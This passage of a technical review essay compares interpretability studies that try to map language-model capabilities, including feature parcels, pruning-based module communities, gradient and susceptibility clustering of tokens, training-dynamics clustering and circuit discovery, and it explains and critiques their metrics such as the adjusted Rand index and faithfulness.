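The clustering step ignores the names of the tasks, but human categories affect nearly every other part of the method. The researchers extracted the capabilities mentioned in 5,683 papers about language models, published at major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, and merged the overlapping ones into a list of 45. They also took the test datasets from these papers, so the features can only form clusters that matter for the kinds of questions AI researchers ask.

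That may explain why so many of the parcels concern facts, with names like "Country Identification", "Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval" and "Wikipedia Fact Retrieval". Many of the datasets are collections of factual questions. Quah's factor analysis of brain maps had the same limitation.

Human labels also influence the parcels' names. The language model that wrote the descriptions received the sentences that activated each parcel and information about which datasets they came from. If most of a parcel's sentences came from a test of ethics, the model might well describe the parcel as one for moral reasoning, even though its features might respond to a certain style of question instead.

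Sun and colleagues linked parcels to capabilities using three kinds of evidence: how active a parcel is on the relevant datasets, how much steering it affects the answers, and how similar its description is to the capability's definition. This similarity counts for half of the score, so a parcel called "Contradiction Analysis" has an advantage in being linked to reasoning, regardless of what its features do.

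The top of the map depends even more on existing categories. The researchers sorted the 45 capabilities into four levels (perception, representation, abstraction and application) based on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning goals from recalling facts to more demanding kinds of thinking. They reported that the descriptions of parcels at each level are closer to that level's definition than to those of the other levels. This result was almost inevitable, because they had linked parcels to capabilities partly by similarity of description and assigned capabilities to levels partly by meaning.

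They offer one independent argument for the hierarchy. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and found that practice at looking up single facts helped the models answer questions that required combining two facts. This supports the idea that one ability is a prerequisite for another, a relation that an ontology could record. But the experiment didn't involve the parcels, so it can't show that the levels exist inside Gemma or Llama.

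Sun and colleagues are careful not to equate a language model's capabilities with human ones. A person who answers a question about an earlier passage has to remember the passage, but a model may still have it in its input and only need to find it. A dataset that tests memory in people could therefore test something closer to search in a model.

Clustering the steps of a single activity might reveal functions instead of topics. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) does this for reasoning. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations for whole sentences of reasoning, but limits it to 5 to 50 features instead of the usual many thousands. With so few features, each has to represent a broad category of reasoning step, which leaves little room for incidental details of language.

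### Module communities in Llama models

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) asked whether a model's parts are organized according to the categories psychologists use. They grouped 53 cognitive skills under four functions: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. They studied three related models with about seven billion weights each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna. The parts they studied, which they call "modules", are whole blocks of weights. Each layer has seven modules, four in the attention heads and three in the MLP.

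No direct measurement connects a skill to a module. The researchers connected them through 174 sets of multiple-choice questions instead. ChatGPT read up to 100 questions from each set and listed the skills that each one requires. Separately, the researchers pruned the models, which means deleting the weights that seem to matter least for a given set of questions. They then scored each module's importance for that set:

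$$\text{importance} = (1 - |\text{change in accuracy}|) \times \text{share of the module's weights kept}$$

If pruning lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points and leaves 80% of a module's weights, the module's importance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To measure a skill's link to a module, the researchers multiplied the module's importance for each question set by the number of questions in that set that require the skill, then summed the results across all 174 sets. Two skills are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same modules. An algorithm then divided the network of skills into "communities" with more connections inside them than chance would predict.

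To compare these communities with psychology's four functions, Bhandari and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index. The ordinary Rand index looks at every pair of items and asks whether two groupings agree on it, either by putting both items in the same group or by putting them in different groups. With $a$ pairs together in both groupings, $b$ pairs apart in both, and $n$ items,

$$\text{RI} = \frac{a+b}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad \text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \text{expected RI}}{\text{maximum RI} - \text{expected RI}}$$

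The earlier toy example shows why the adjustment matters. The algorithm produced the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}, while psychologists labelled A and C "memory", B "attention" and D "vision". The groupings agree on three of the six pairs of tasks, A–D, B–C and B–D, which both keep apart. The Rand index is therefore 0.5, but shuffling the labels at random would give an average of 0.61. On the adjusted index, 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than random ones would. Here it is (0.5 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = −0.29, so the agreement is worse than chance.

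For the skill communities, the adjusted index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 across all three models, both pruning methods and every amount of pruning tested. The communities therefore carried almost no information about which skills psychologists group together.

This clear result may reflect ChatGPT's labels more than how Llama works. If ChatGPT chose "reasoning" and "problem-solving" for exactly the same questions, the two skills would have identical links to every module, however Llama worked. Skills that often occur in the same sets of questions will tend to fall in the same community for this reason alone. The list of skills also suits people better than language models. It includes echoic memory (the brief memory for sounds) and visual processing speed, neither of which a text-only model could use to answer a question.

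Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the modules into communities by the skills they share, and found that each community had a distinct mix of skills. If these communities are specialised, training only the relevant community's modules should improve a skill efficiently. They tested this by fine-tuning, or further training, on questions that matched a community's mix of skills. They compared training only that community's modules, an equal number of random modules, and all the modules.

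Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy. The matching modules changed more than the random ones, but training them gave no better accuracy than training the random ones. The researchers conclude that the models' knowledge is spread out, so useful learning doesn't have to happen in particular modules.

However, the random condition wasn't very random, because the researchers matched each module in the community with one of the same type only one or two layers away. Neighbouring layers may well do similar work, in which case training either would help about equally even if the model had specialised regions. The experiment is therefore better evidence against precise boundaries between modules than against specialisation in general.

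Bhandari and colleagues say that, unlike in their models, skills of the same type tend to occupy distinct regions in the human brain. Anderson's work on neural reuse suggests that this overstates the difference. If the functions psychologists describe don't divide the brain into separate regions either, a poor match in Llama is less surprising.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. One study finds functional clusters that recur across models and respond to intervention, while the other finds that clusters match psychology no better than chance and that targeting them doesn't help.

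| | NeuroCogMap | Module communities |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A group of features, often from several layers | A whole block of weights |
| Labels | 45 capabilities from AI papers, and descriptions written after clustering | 53 skills in four functions from psychology |
| What counts as a match | Doing better than random or unrelated parcels | Reproducing a complete grouping better than chance |
| Intervention | Strengthening or suppressing features during an answer | Further training of some of the weights |

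The choice of unit to analyse may matter most. Each module contains tens of millions of weights and supports many features. Like large brain regions, modules could look unspecialised because they contain several smaller specialised parts. If features for law and arithmetic depend on the same module, pruning will show that the module matters for both subjects, while a sparse autoencoder can still separate the features.

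The labels also make it easier for NeuroCogMap to succeed. A language model writes each description to fit an existing parcel, so every parcel gets a label that suits it to some extent. Bhandari and colleagues fixed their four functions in advance, and their method could not adjust them to fit the model, which makes it a riskier test of psychology's categories. NeuroCogMap is better suited to finding categories that psychology lacks, although its names and capabilities mostly come from what people already study.

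The studies' standards for a match differ just as much. A parcel passes if its sentences are more alike than sentences from different parcels. All 270 parcels could pass without resembling any list of mental functions. The adjusted Rand index is high only if the overall groupings agree. Both studies could be right, because models could contain hundreds of coherent parcels that don't combine into memory, language, executive function and social cognition.

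Researchers could test this by applying the stricter standard to NeuroCogMap's data. They could cluster its 45 capabilities according to which parcels respond to them, without using the similarity of their descriptions. The adjusted Rand index would then measure how closely the clusters match the four levels based on Bloom's taxonomy. A score near zero would suggest that the parcels are real but the hierarchy comes from the researchers. A high score would be much better evidence for the hierarchy than the comparison of descriptions.

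### Clusters that don't start from straight directions

All the work on features assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction, which may be wrong for some concepts. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, for instance, an autoencoder might need several features to cover the circle, and none of them would represent the whole week. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes such cases as groups of features that vary together and form a single manifold, a shape such as a curve or a curved surface inside a space with many more dimensions.

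In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (October 2026), Specht, Krey and colleagues clustered activations directly, without an autoencoder. They took 100,000 tokens from 5,000 sentences, compressed each token's activations to 50 numbers with a method that can follow curved shapes, and looked for dense regions. They repeated this for every layer of nine models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Unlike k-means, their algorithm doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave tokens unclustered. In the typical layer, only about 45% of tokens belonged to a cluster, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones.

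A complete taxonomy would have to account for the other 55% of tokens. They may belong to clusters smaller than the researchers' 50-token minimum, or the model may not divide them into distinct types at all. K-means would have hidden this problem because it assigns every token to a cluster.

To compare two layers or two models, Specht and colleagues generalised the Rand index to tokens that belong to a cluster only partly. For each pair of tokens, $s_P(i,j)$ measures how similar their cluster memberships are in one layer or model, and $s_Q(i,j)$ does the same in the other. With $N$ tokens, the score is

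$$1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| s_P(i,j) - s_Q(i,j) \right|$$

This measure equals the ordinary Rand index when every token belongs entirely to one cluster. Like the ordinary index, it isn't corrected for chance, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean 70% of the way to perfect agreement. The scores are more useful for ranking. Adjacent layers should be especially similar, and this measure separated them from other layers by about 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 for a common measure that assumes straight directions.

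By this score, Qwen models of different sizes had strongly similar clusters, but models from different families had only weakly similar ones. This is compatible with Gemma and Llama sharing some parcels, because two models can have some clusters in common and still divide most of their activity differently. Sun and colleagues picked out the best-matching parcels and compared them with random pairs, while Specht and colleagues compared complete groupings.

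Training changes the clusters as well. Specht and colleagues followed one Llama-based model through its later training, and the largest shift came when developers first fine-tuned it on example answers. In another test, clusters often covered both English sentences and their Mandarin translations in Qwen, less often in Llama, and not at all in GPT-2, which the researchers included as an English-only comparison. If meaning alone determined the clusters, a sentence and its translation should fall into similar ones in any model that understands both languages. The difference between Qwen and Llama therefore suggests that a list of clusters from one model may not suit another.

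A language model labelled the clusters in two of the models, Llama and Qwen. In Llama, about 45% were grammatical and 46% were about meaning, compared with 53% and 40% in Qwen. More than nine in ten clusters in both models reflected the token the model was processing, and none reflected only the token it was about to produce. Clusters with evidence of both tokens became more common in later layers, but even there the clusters mostly describe what the text contains rather than what the model does with it.

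## Can text be sorted by how a language model processes it?

Listing a language model's skills requires finding groups of text that the model processes in the same way, regardless of topic. Since 2023, several research teams have looked for such groups by measuring how a model arrives at each prediction or when it learned to make that prediction.

### Predictions that depend on the same weights

This work began with a theory about why larger models do better. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. As models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn in discrete chunks called quanta. Each quantum is a fact or basic skill that a model either has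 or lacks. In this theory, models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them. The average loss falls smoothly because it combines thousands of small drops.

The theory also predicts the shape of the curve. Suppose the $k$-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens it helps with. If a model has the first $n$ quanta, the loss it could still remove depends on the combined share of all the others:

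$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law, like the one researchers observe when they train models of different sizes. In the models Michaud and colleagues measured, $\alpha$ was about 0.083, so doubling the number of quanta would remove only about 6% of the remaining avoidable loss.

A full list of a model's quanta would be close to a list of its skills, though without the relations that an ontology needs. To look for quanta, the researchers computed a gradient for each token, which is a list of how much the loss on that token would change if each weight changed slightly. If two predictions use the same part of the model, changing the weights in that part should affect both, so their gradients should point in similar directions. For gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, the similarity is

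$$S_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{|g_i|\,|g_j|}\right)$$

The similarity between two tokens is 1 if their gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. Suppose a model has three weights, and the gradients for three tokens are (4, 3, 0), (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The first two tokens depend on the same two weights and have a similarity of 0.91. The third depends on a different weight, and its similarity to each of the others is 0.5.

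They then used spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as a network with links weighted by these similarities. The algorithm gives each token a short list of coordinates so that strongly linked tokens are close together, then runs k-means on the coordinates.

For the main test, the researchers used the smallest model then in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The model has 19 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. The researchers chose 10,000 tokens that it had predicted correctly with a probability above 90%, leaving out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text, and set the number of clusters to 400.

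Many, but not all, of the clusters were coherent. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, but Michaud and colleagues read through them and found that the predictions usually had a consistent reason too. In one cluster, the predicted tokens were different numbers, because the model was continuing numbered sequences by adding one. When they applied the method to a model trained on children's stories, one cluster contained only the word "time" after "Once upon a". Another contained nouns that the story had already mentioned, which is closer to a skill than completing a fixed phrase.

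On an artificial task with 500 known subtasks, gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, but the clusters were the wrong sizes. On a plot of cluster size against rank, the slope was about −1.1 instead of the correct −1.4. The method can therefore misplace cluster boundaries even when correct ones exist. For Pythia, the slope was −1.24 and the theory predicted −1.08. These values agree within the researchers' estimated uncertainty, but that uncertainty is 0.2 or more, so the agreement only weakly supports the theory.

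The method also assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic. For most tokens, the loss falls at several model sizes, as it would if the prediction depended on several quanta.

### Responses to small changes in the training data

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, describe each token by its "susceptibilities". These estimate how each component of a model, such as an attention head, would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context. The researchers don't retrain the model to find out. They make many small random changes to its weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and calculate

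$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\right]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in the model's average loss when only component $C$ changes, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ in context $x$, and $L$ is the average loss over all text. A negative susceptibility means that the changes to the component that raise the average loss most tend to raise the loss on this token even more.

The main model was a version of Pythia with 14 million weights. Each token gets a list of 32 numbers, one for each of the model's components, whereas a gradient has one number for every weight. The shorter list made it practical to analyse 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including computer code, court rulings, medical papers and emails.

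To cluster the tokens, Gordon and colleagues linked each one to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance. Conductance is the share of a group's total link weight that leads outside the group. The algorithm starts from a random token, finds the best-separated group around it, sets that group aside and starts again. It rejects groups in the dense middle of the data, where there are no clear boundaries.

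It found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each, and about 36% of the tokens didn't belong to any cluster. The clusters often separate different uses of the same symbol. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and most opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Other clusters group different words with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

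Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis using random changes chosen without regard to their effect on the loss. This produced only 288 clusters, which no longer separated opening quotation marks from closing ones. The original clusters therefore depend on what the model has learned, not just on the effects of disturbing any network.

A language model named the clusters and people reviewed the names. The researchers also read 30 examples from each of 12 clusters, some handpicked and some chosen at random. In seven of the clusters, including all the randomly chosen ones, more than 90% of the examples fitted a single theme. About half of the 510 clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature in a slightly larger Pythia model, which is encouraging because the two methods use quite different measurements.

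The clusters also persist in larger models. Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities of the same tokens in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The conductance of the original clusters stayed well below 1 in all five, while random groups of tokens had a conductance of about 1. However, all these models were trained on the Pile, so the test doesn't show that a model trained on other text would have the same clusters.

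When the researchers clustered the larger models from scratch, they found fewer clusters than in the smallest model (between 241 and 358, with 249 in the largest), and they had already seen most of the patterns in the smallest model. If the clusters were a list of capabilities, larger models should have more of them, because they can do more. The drop may have a technical cause, since the random changes are harder to sample in a large model and distances between longer lists of numbers are noisier. Either way, the number of clusters is not a good measure of how much a model can do.

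Gordon and colleagues propose that tokens cluster when they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned those reasons. A cluster therefore partly reflects patterns in the training text. A person could learn from web pages alone that HTML tags come in pairs, but the cluster is evidence that the model responds to this pattern in a distinctive way.

### Tokens that the model learned together

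The gradient and susceptibility methods put a token in at most one cluster, even if predicting it takes several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) avoids this with a method called POLCA. When a model acquires a skill, its loss should fall at about the same time on every token that needs the skill. If a token needs two skills, the loss on that token may fall twice, and the two falls can be hard to tell apart in a single curve.

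POLCA separates them by direction in the space of weights. Each training step changes all the weights at once, but we can write the step as a sum of movements in different directions. For token $x$ and direction $b$, the resulting change in loss is approximately

$$\Delta_b(x) \approx \left(b \cdot \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\right)\left(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\right)$$

The first factor is how steeply the token's loss changes in that direction, and the second is how far training moved the weights $\theta$ in that direction. Suppose the slopes in two directions are −2 and 1, and training moves the weights by 0.3 and 0.2. The loss changes by −0.6 and +0.2, for a total of −0.4. The second movement made the prediction worse, which can't be seen from the total alone. The full method adds a small correction for the curvature of the loss.

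Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the average loss curved most sharply at regular points in training, then dropped any in which the loss rose overall. For each token, they added up the changes in loss along each direction to get a curve over training. They clustered these curves separately for each direction, so a token can belong to several clusters.

They first tried this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 457 + 268, for example, 7 + 8 makes 15, so the model has to carry a 1 to the tens. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but didn't isolate carrying. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one, compared with 97% in the best POLCA cluster.

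This shows that the curves contain information about carrying, but the test was favourable. The 97% is the best result from up to 50 directions, and the researchers had tuned the clustering settings on this same task. Someone who had never heard of carrying would have to recognise that cluster among all the others. The choice of directions may also matter less than the splitting, because the best cluster from random directions still reached 90%, but random directions revealed far fewer of the sudden late improvements that the researchers were looking for.

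The English experiment used a model with 40 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, and tracked its loss on 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. In one cluster, the model predicted "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated appositives, which rename the noun before them (as in "Paris, the capital of France"), from similar phrases such as items in a list. Along it, the loss on one group tended to rise when the loss on the other fell. Ordinary loss curves revealed only a simpler skill, completing nouns that the model splits into several tokens.

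These clusters reflect grammar partly because of how they were labelled. Software tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three before it, and the researchers kept only clusters they could describe with very few tags. They then refined the descriptions by reading examples. A cluster of tokens that require knowledge of geography would probably have failed this filter, and Kangaslahti and colleagues say the discarded directions probably contain other skills.

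### Categories of reasoning step

A single token may be too small a unit to reveal anything like a capability. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which first appeared in October 2025, instead uses whole sentences from the reasoning that "thinking models" write out before they answer a question. The researchers collected about 430,000 sentences and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. The small autoencoder described earlier then represented each sentence using at most three of its categories.

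Another language model read 100 of the sentences that activated each category most and 100 random ones from the same cluster, then named the category. The names include "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results". To check the names, a person labelled the 15 categories from one model without seeing the existing names. Eight of the person's labels matched, six matched partly and one didn't.

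The person tended to name the subject matter where the language model named a mental operation. For example, the person labeled one cluster "Calculate physical properties", and the language model labeled it "Applying Known Formulas". The researchers prefer the language model's version, but they had told it that the sentences shared a role in reasoning and asked it to identify their "cognitive function". It would probably have named a function even if the sentences shared only a topic.

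The researchers scored each set of categories by averaging three measures, all of which depend on a language model's judgement:

- Consistency is how accurately the model can use a category's name and description to pick out its sentences from others.
- Completeness is how well the model thinks each sentence fits its assigned category.
- Independence is the share of pairs of categories that the model considers sufficiently different.

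Scores rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20, and the researchers chose between 5 and 15 for each model. These scores are useful for choosing among sets of categories, but they depend on the quality of the descriptions as well as the clusters. The researchers had first tried to measure independence from the directions of the autoencoder's features, but gave up because the similarities were close to 1 for every set, which made the categories hardly distinct by that measure.

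This also complicates a check on stability. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder from five different random starting points, an average of 93% of its categories had a match in another run, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.7. If the categories within one run were that similar to one another, two different categories could also count as a match.

The strongest evidence for the categories comes from using them to steer a model. The researchers used a base model and a thinking model that developers had made by training the base model further. For each category, they learned a direction that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning. The base model then answered mathematics questions while the thinking model ran alongside it. Wherever the two would have written different tokens, the autoencoder identified the thinking model's current category, and the researchers added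 the matching direction to the base model's activations.

For the largest model trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, steering raised accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 69.5% to 95.5%, closing about 94% of the gap to the thinking model's 97.2%. Across four such models and three tests, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap, compared with 11% for five models whose training included imitating worked examples. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their method may just be worse at finding the right directions for models that learned by imitation.

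In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering with the right category closed about 77% of the gap, while steering with a random one closed only 20% to 28%. This difference is better evidence of function than a coherent set of examples, but it doesn't show that these are the best categories. Any grouping with a separately trained direction for each group might do worse with shuffled groups. A fairer comparison would train directions for a rival grouping, such as one based on the subject of each sentence. The categories also lean towards mathematics, and some are for numerical calculation, although the original questions covered many subjects.

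### Grouping the clusters upwards

Most of the token clusters correspond to patterns such as the end of a sentence, the indentation in a program or the start of a multiple-choice option. Gordon and colleagues say that even their most abstract clusters, such as one for words like "therefore" and "hence", are quite low-level. A capability in the usual sense, such as writing a web page or solving an algebra problem, would draw on dozens of these patterns.

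The design of the studies explains some of this. They clustered predictions of single tokens, mostly in tiny models, and Michaud and colleagues kept only the predictions the model was most confident about. Larger models might have more abstract clusters, although the larger Pythia models didn't show many new ones.

Merging similar clusters would give broader categories, but these are unlikely to be capabilities. Clusters for different kinds of opening bracket might merge into one for opening brackets in general. Each original cluster would then be a kind of the merged one, which could give a sensible hierarchy of patterns. But a capability such as writing a web page involves steps that have little in common, so an algorithm that merges similar things would be unlikely to group them. Gordon and colleagues sorted their clusters by hand into grammar, mathematics, code, formatting, fixed word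 pairs and a remainder, which describe kinds of text more than things a model can do.

A capability is more like a whole made of different parts, so describing it requires "part of" relations. Gordon and colleagues partly capture these by linking one cluster to another when tokens from the first often appear in the contexts of the second. In HTML, the links run from the opening bracket to the tag name, its attributes and the closing tag. In mathematics problems, they run from "Let" or "Suppose" through variable names to an instruction such as "Calculate", and then the answer. These chains are much closer than single clusters to what people mean by a capability.

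However, a link between two patterns shows only that one tends to come before the other in the text. If many of the web pages were recipes, the same rule could link HTML tags to lists of ingredients. To find out whether the model uses one pattern to predict the other, researchers could disrupt the components that respond most to opening tags and see whether the model gets worse at closing them.

The order in which a model learns its skills could reveal another kind of relation between them. Michaud and colleagues suggest that quanta may form a hierarchy in which some depend on others, as carrying presumably depends on adding single digits. POLCA's curves could show which came first. But in Michaud's theory, models also learn common skills before rare ones, so a skill could come first without being a prerequisite. Researchers could test for a real dependency by removing examples of the earlier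 skill from the training data and checking whether the model then learns the later one more slowly. Sun and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies tested a similar dependency by adding practice instead of removing it. These experiments require training a model several times, which is practical for models as small as the ones in these studies.

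## Does one named task correspond to one circuit?

Michaud and colleagues grouped predictions by their gradients, without naming any skill in advance. Most researchers who study circuits instead name a task, such as addition, and look for the part of the model that performs it. The result is useful for an ontology only if the name corresponds to one way of processing text, and there is now good evidence that it sometimes doesn't.

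### The usual workflow

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe a workflow that most circuit studies share. The researcher chooses a task and writes a dataset of prompts for it. For each prompt $x_i$, an attribution method gives every connection $e$ in the model a score, and the researcher averages the scores over all $n$ prompts:

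$$\bar{s}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i)$$

The researcher then keeps the top-ranked connections, adding more until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, usually 80% or more. The measure of this is the faithfulness score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. $G$ is the full model, and $C$ is the model when only the circuit works normally and every other connection carries activations from a different prompt. $\varnothing$ is the baseline, in which every connection carries those activations. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −1 for the baseline, the faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Faithfulness is above 1 if $m$ is higher for the circuit than for the full model, and below 0 if $m$ is lower for the circuit than for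 the baseline.

The averaging step relies on the model handling every prompt in the same way. Suppose half the prompts depend on connection A and the other half on connection B. Each connection scores 10 on the prompts that depend on it and 0 on the rest, so both average 5. If every other connection averages 1, A and B are both included in the circuit. The circuit then works on all the prompts, and you can't tell from its faithfulness that no prompt used both connections.

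### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was arithmetic, with prompts like "10 + 50 =", and the other was entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to output the contents of one box. They extracted circuits from Llama 3.1 8B using 600 prompts at a time and kept 5% of the model's connections.

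| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works well on both. The mixed circuit also seems to combine the other two. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one and 2% in neither. A researcher with only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily conclude that the model solves both kinds of prompt with one mechanism, so high faithfulness can't be evidence of a single mechanism.

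The result held across the ten combinations of model and task pair that they tested with the same attribution method. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. With edge attribution patching, a cruder method, the pattern appeared in seven of nine combinations. One exception was arithmetic with entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging can therefore hide a second mechanism either by including it in the mixed circuit or by leaving most of it out.

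### Variants of the same task

Prompts that share a task name may still rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks (arithmetic, entity binding, sequence completion and indirect object identification), changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of thing named. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list. In indirect object identification, it reads something like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". One variant of this task replaces the names with labels such as "Person X".

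A circuit was extracted for each variant of a task and tested on the prompts of the task's other variants. A transfer failed if the circuit performed worse on another variant's prompts than that variant's own circuit did, by more than a noise threshold estimated by resampling the 200 test prompts.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
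| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Many of those pairs also include the same few circuits.

The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. One variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap, as Rai and colleagues suggest. But one of the circuits may also have been extracted poorly. In Qwen2.5 7B, when the prompt asked about the last of eight boxes, that variant's own circuit scored 0.93 and the first-box circuit scored 0.27. The first-box circuit scored only 0.80 on its own prompts, so it was incomplete even for the variant it came from.

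The test also fails a circuit only for scoring too low, not too high. A Qwen circuit for prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two, meaning its preference for the right answer was nearly twice as strong as the full model's, and this counted as a successful transfer. Some of the 43 pairs that transferred both ways may therefore match less well than they appear to in the table.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Three of them are the same pair, indirect object identification with names and with letters, in three different models. In GPT-2, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. Noise is unlikely to have caused the same pair to fail in all three models.

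Other cases are closer to the noise threshold. One of the entity-binding pairs fell short by 5.9 percentage points in one direction, against a threshold of 5.3. The threshold also omits an important source of noise, the choice of prompts, since a different set might have produced a different circuit for the same variant. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Circuits from two separate halves of one variant's prompts overlapped by 0.58, which gives a baseline for this noise. The median overlap between variants was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Only the last group looks much less alike than two circuits found for the same variant.

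All three entity-binding failures involve the last of the eight boxes. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) offers a possible reason. It proposes that models can retrieve an object by its position in the list, by the word in the question, or by a pointer that leads from the object back to itself. If how much a model relies on each method depends on the object's position, circuits for positions far apart in the list should differ.

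### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose a remedy called data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups before any averaging. Their version of it has five steps:

1. Compute the attribution scores for each prompt separately. GPT-2 has about 32,000 connections and Llama 3.1 8B about a million.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total attribution, ignoring plus and minus signs. Give these connections a 1 and the rest a 0.
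3. Compress each prompt's list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of connections that vary most between prompts.
4. Cluster the prompts with k-means.
5. Extract a circuit from each cluster in the usual way.

Suppose a prompt's scores are 60, −30, 9.5 and 0.5. Their absolute values add up to 100, and the first three account for 99.5, so the list becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. This makes prompts easier to compare, but it discards how much each connection matters and whether it pushes the model towards or away from the right answer.

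When the researchers mixed prompts from several tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. Most of the circuits scored well on their own task and near zero on the others, whereas circuits from random groups worked moderately well on every task. The algorithm succeeded without task labels. But prompts about boxes are worded very differently from sums, so sorting the prompts by wording might have worked just as well. The researchers compared their clusters only with random groups, which doesn't rule this out.

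Variants of one task are a harder test because their wording is more alike. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. All the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The circuits from these clusters divided clearly between the two variants in four of the seven cases and less clearly in one more. Circuits from random groups produced such a division in two cases.

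For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants, which someone studying a new task wouldn't know. When they used the gap statistic to choose the number instead, they typically got ten clusters for sets with only two or three variants.

Clusters can also separate prompts that don't need separate circuits. In Llama, the algorithm perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three. Yet the circuits for the two variants were interchangeable, since both scored 0.93 on the shorter sums and 0.90 on the longer ones. This example supports Rai and colleagues' decision to treat their clusters as hypotheses to test.

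### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

Even a circuit for one narrowly defined task can contain many separate parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) extracted an arithmetic circuit from Llama 3 8B with a faithfulness of 0.96. They examined the individual neurons that promote the answer and found that about 200 per layer (1.5%) were enough.

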